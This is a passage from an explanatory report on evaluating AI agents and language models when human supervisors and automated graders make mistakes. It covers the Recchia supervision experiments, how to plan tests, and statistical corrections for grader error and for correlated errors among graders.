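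Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. They gave an answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

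Chatting with the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. According to the published figures, the model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, and people ended up with the right answer on 72 of those (37.5%), fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. On the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, people gave the wrong answer on about 100, so as supervisors they added more errors than they corrected.

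Even the 72 successes overstate how well people judged. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, put together useful information from its replies, or both. Those participants did supervise the model, but their methods may not work on a model that makes its mistakes consistently.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. To reduce it, the researchers had half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. These participants did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

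In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes, compared with the three to ten minutes that Wen and colleagues' evaluators had. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The group with the list got 73% of questions right and the group without it got 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from the model. After twenty minutes of checking, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

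This difference wasn't significant either, but the experiment does rule out a large benefit from the list. Individual scores varied little, and the 95% interval for the list's effect runs from about three percentage points worse to one point better. The pendulum study, by contrast, left open the possibility that background had a large effect.

Participants in both experiments judged finished answers, and the researchers didn't train a model on those judgments. The models used are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the mistakes they still make may be harder to find.

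### Planning a test

An evaluator first has to decide how many people to recruit and how much feedback to collect from each. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so extra judgements from her add less information than judgements from somebody new. If *k* supervisors give *m* judgements each, and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person, the data are worth about as much as this number of independent judgements:

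$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In most of the instruction experiments, groups of about ten people made 50 comparisons each. With a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons by the same person, those 500 comparisons are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. Fifty people making ten comparisons each would provide the equivalent of 263. Ten people could never provide the equivalent of more than 100, however many comparisons they made. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues appear to have run their significance tests on individual comparisons, which would make their p-values too small. Recchia and colleagues avoided this in their second experiment by calculating one score per person and comparing the scores.

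Testing each person both while attentive and while distracted can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the share of cups that a trained robot gets right varies between supervisors with a standard deviation of ten points, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss from distraction. With separate groups, that takes about 128 people in total. If each person instead trains one robot in each condition, and the two results have a correlation of 0.6, about 27 people are enough.

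The order then has to be random or balanced, because people improve with practice and get tired. With the cup-sorting robot, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used each of the six possible orders for two people. They also changed the cups' colours between rounds to show that the robot was starting again. Muslimani and Taylor don't report the order in which people trained the two agents. If the new method usually came second, practice could explain some of its advantage. Balancing the order isn't enough when the first condition has a lasting effect. Somebody who has learned to calculate regret can't become an untrained supervisor again, so studies of instruction need separate groups.

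If the finished product will learn from one household, each supervisor in the test should train a separate copy of the agent. In the instruction experiments, the researchers pooled each group's judgements before training agents on them. An agent can do well on pooled judgements even if it would have failed with one person's feedback alone. GUIDE trained agents separately for each person and plotted the share of trainers whose agents reached each score. Luck in training also affects the result, so the evaluator should train several copies from each person's feedback where possible. Language models usually learn from many raters at once, so for them the evaluator should compare models trained by different groups of raters.

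Test sessions should be as long as supervision sessions in actual use and have the same interruptions. If people will supervise the robot for months, test participants should return on several days, because a supervisor who has seen the robot succeed for a week may stop watching it.

The evaluator also has to define failure before the test starts. For the kitchen robot, a supervisor's result could count as a failure if, after an hour of her feedback, the robot puts fewer than 90% of cups on the right shelf or does worse than it did before the feedback. As before, 29 successes out of 29 would show that at least nine in ten supervisors would succeed, but a plan that allows one failure needs 45 successes out of 46.

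The plan must also state who can be excluded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced participants who were inattentive or misunderstood the task, and Recchia and colleagues replaced people in their first experiment who answered too quickly or failed too many comprehension questions. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study of how instructions or arguments affect people who follow them, but in a test of whether a robot can cope with fallible supervisors, they remove the supervisors most relevant to the test. If an evaluator recruits 36 people, dismisses seven for not paying attention, and finds that the robot works for the other 29, it may work for only 81% of the people who will use it.

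## Grading results when the graders also err

Suppose the babysitter trains one kitchen robot and the household trains another. One cup in ten is a glass mug, which the babysitter still mistakes for a glass. Her robot puts the glass mugs on the upper shelf, so it gets 90% of cups right, but she scores it at 100%. The household's robot gets every cup right, but she scores it at 90%. If her scores decide which robot stays, the household will keep the worse one.

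An evaluation is circular when results are graded using the same mistaken belief that caused the error. A second supervisor who held that belief would give the same scores, even if she had never met the first. The reference outcomes used for grading therefore have to be free of the supervisor's mistaken beliefs as well as her influence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern when language models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

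### Choosing a reference outcome

The table ranks possible reference outcomes from most to least independent of the supervisors who trained the agent.

| Reference outcome | Example in the kitchen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or programmatic check | A tag reader under each shelf records which cups are on it | Covers only what it measures, and somebody has to write its rule |
| Delayed consequences | Cups the household has had to move, or found broken, a week later | Slow, and the robot may not be the cause |
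| Experts with more time | A member of the household inspects every cup by hand | Expensive, and experts can share misconceptions too |
| Other raters | A second babysitter watches the same video | Same camera angle, same instructions and often the same beliefs |
| The same raters | The babysitter grades her own robot | Repeats all her misconceptions |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A program can be less independent than it looks, as with the success classifiers in HIL-SERL, which learned from examples that operators produced. An independent check can also be incomplete. The tag reader doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the robot, but it can't detect a chipped glass, so a person may also need to inspect some of the cups.

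### When people grade agents they have trained

Solomon and colleagues measured how well people judge updates to an agent based on their own feedback. The 280 participants knew how many points each ball in the grid world was worth, and each corrected an agent over five rounds. One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them, using either the board where they had just corrected the agent, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

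In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but 65% improved the average score over 18 boards, the reference outcome.

When an update had lowered the average score, people who again watched the corrected board chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the most revealing board did so 72.7% of the time. The first group was the best at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They probably saw a real improvement on that board and assumed it applied to the others.

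They were also about as satisfied with what they saw as the group with the most revealing board, and they rated it higher on how well it showed the effect of their feedback. An evaluator who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference.

However, the software found the most revealing board by calculating both policies' true scores, which already show which policy is better. Without a known score, the software could show people where the two policies act most differently, but this experiment didn't test that. The updates also came from a set of six ready-made policies, and ordinary training may produce smaller changes that are harder to see.

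### Correcting for known errors

Evaluators can often obtain reference outcomes for only some cases. They can use those cases to measure the graders' errors and correct the overall result.

Let θ be the true success rate. Let s be the share of good work that graders pass, called the correct-pass rate, and f the share of bad work that they pass, called the false-pass rate. The observed pass rate, q, includes both good and bad work:

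$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. It depends on three assumptions:

1. Graders pass good work more often than bad work. If s and f are equal, the pass rate contains no information about success.
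2. The error rates apply to the work being graded. The evaluator must measure them with the same graders, on good and bad work typical of the policy under test.
3. The reference outcome is correct.

The cases used to measure the graders need not have the same success rate as the real work, so an evaluator can include a much higher share of failures, provided the failures are typical.

In the following invented example, graders assess a robot before and after training.

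| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 86% |
| Good work that graders pass | 95% | 95% |
| Bad work that graders pass | 40% | 60% |
| True success rate | 72.7% | 74.3% |

The apparent gain is six points, but the real gain is 1.6 points. Graders pass more of the bad work after training because the faults they could catch have become rarer. Correcting the result with the error rates from before training would have given 83.6%, a gain of 11 points, which is further from the real gain than the uncorrected figure.

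In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Mistral Large graded the answers, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The shared rates didn't fit both models because the grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler compared two different models rather than one model before and after training, but the formula fails for the same reason in both cases.

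### Uncertainty in the error rates

The robot example treats the error rates as exact, but an evaluator has to estimate them from a limited number of cases. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the approximate variance of the corrected result:

$$\frac{V_q + \theta^2 V_s + (1-\theta)^2 V_f}{(s-f)^2}$$

Each V is the variance of a measured rate, calculated by multiplying the rate by one minus the rate and dividing by the number of cases used to measure it. Those are all the graded cases for q, the good cases used to measure the graders for s, and the bad cases used to measure them for f. With 1,000 graded deliveries and 100 cases of each kind, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 9 points before training and 13 points after. The margin on the 1.6-point gain is about 16 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the robot improved.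 Even grading an unlimited number of deliveries would reduce the 13-point margin only to about 11, because the uncertainty in the graders' error rates would remain.

Using the reference outcome directly can be better than correcting for grader error. With a 26% failure rate, the evaluator would have to check about 390 random deliveries to find 100 bad ones, and those checks alone would give the success rate to within about four percentage points. The correction makes more sense when failures are easy to produce, as some seeded cases are, or when graders rarely pass bad work.

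Tests of automated graders support this. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of eight language models as graders and answerers on a set of text questions. The correction would need fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only six pairings, even without counting the work of finding enough wrong answers. No pairing would save labels on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's text answers correctly, but the correction would still need four times as many human labels as direct checking. *The RAT* (2026) added automated grades to 200 human-labelled cases and concluded that even a large number of automated grades could not replace a modest number of human labels, because the grader passed too many failures.

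PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, avoids some of these problems by starting from the reference outcomes. Suppose 150 of 200 randomly checked deliveries (75%) are correct. Graders passed 88% of those 200 but only 86% of all deliveries, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the estimate by a fraction of the two-point difference. With the error rates from after training, the best fraction is about 0.56, which gives 73.9%. If the graders were guessing, the fraction would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 75%.

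This method needs reference outcomes from each policy under test. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. The grader was too poor for even a better method to fully correct its errors.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges based on the human labels. This can introduce some bias, but it makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also estimated error rates separately for different levels of grader confidence.

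### When human and automated graders share errors

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries and gets 700 right. A human checker passes all 700, along with 120 of the 300 failures in which the damage faces away from the camera. An automated grader using the same video gives identical verdicts. If the evaluator treats the human's verdicts as the truth, the automated grader appears perfect, and correcting its pass rate against those verdicts leaves it at 82%, although the true success rate is 70%.

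Choi and colleagues show how to correct for a human checker's errors as well. This requires knowing the checker's error rates, which have to be estimated on cases with a more reliable reference. To recover the automated grader's error rates, the evaluator also has to assume that the checker and the grader err independently given the true quality of the work, which is false here because they share a camera.

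Automated graders often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten graders built from five openly available language models, each with two sets of instructions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so by the formula used earlier for repeated judgements, the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders. Three stronger models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders.

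Ignoring these correlations can produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of answers using ten graders' votes on 100 pairs. In 28% of the comparisons on one type of question, the difference was statistically significant only if they treated all 1,000 votes as independent.

Asking the same model again isn't a solution either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgements of the same item in every setting it examined. People may be more independent of models than models are of each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four language models tried to detect synthetic images. Correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. This is only one task, and people and models may share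 more errors on others, for example if both prefer longer answers.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study how to decide what to do next when graders may share a bias. Suppose a grader prefers the longer of two answers, and two reviewers agree with her. They may agree because she is right or because they also like long answers. A method that treats their verdicts as independent can, as with Advise, become almost certain of a wrong label. Yang and colleagues' method allows for both explanations when choosing whether to accept the label, have another reviewer check it, get a fresh label, or refer the case for a final decision.

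The paper also identifies conditions in which further reviews can't distinguish the two explanations but a fresh label can. In tests with shared bias, tracking correctness and bias jointly rather than separately reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%. The gain was modest, and the method is guaranteed to choose the best action only when how the graders' biases affect their verdicts is known.

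### When there is no reference outcome

Without a reference outcome, an evaluator can still calculate bounds on the true success rate. If graders pass 86% of a robot's work, and nothing is assumed about their errors, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the evaluator assumes that graders pass at least 90% of good work and between 20% and 60% of bad work, the true rate must be between 65% and 94%. This range is only as reliable as the assumptions, and it is too wide to detect most improvements.

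A reference that covers only some of the work may not help much. Suppose a camera covers one shelf and records 200 of 1,000 deliveries, and 150 of those are correct. If nothing is known about the other 800, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If the 200 were instead a random sample of all the deliveries, the estimated success rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six points.

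Disagreement between graders sets a minimum for their errors. If two graders give different verdicts on 20% of cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar reasoning to detect, from graders' verdicts, when at least one of them must fall below a minimum accuracy. Its example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers and no answer key.

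The weakness of this approach is that it sets no upper limit on graders' possible accuracy when they agree. The human checker and the automated grader never disagreed, although each was wrong about 12% of all deliveries. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that such alarms cannot establish whether graders are wrong when the correct answers are unknown. It recommends that researchers who publish answer keys based on experts' judgements also report what the experts' disagreements imply about their possible accuracy.

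The evaluator can also test the agent and graders on similar tasks with known answers, as sandwiching does. This gives real error rates, but they may not carry over to the tasks that matter. When Fiedler's second grader, Gemma 4 31B, graded Gemma 3's answers, the gap between its correct-pass and false-pass rates was 64 percentage points in mathematics but only 18 in biology. An evaluator with answers only for the mathematics questions would have greatly overestimated how well Gemma 4 could grade the biology ones.
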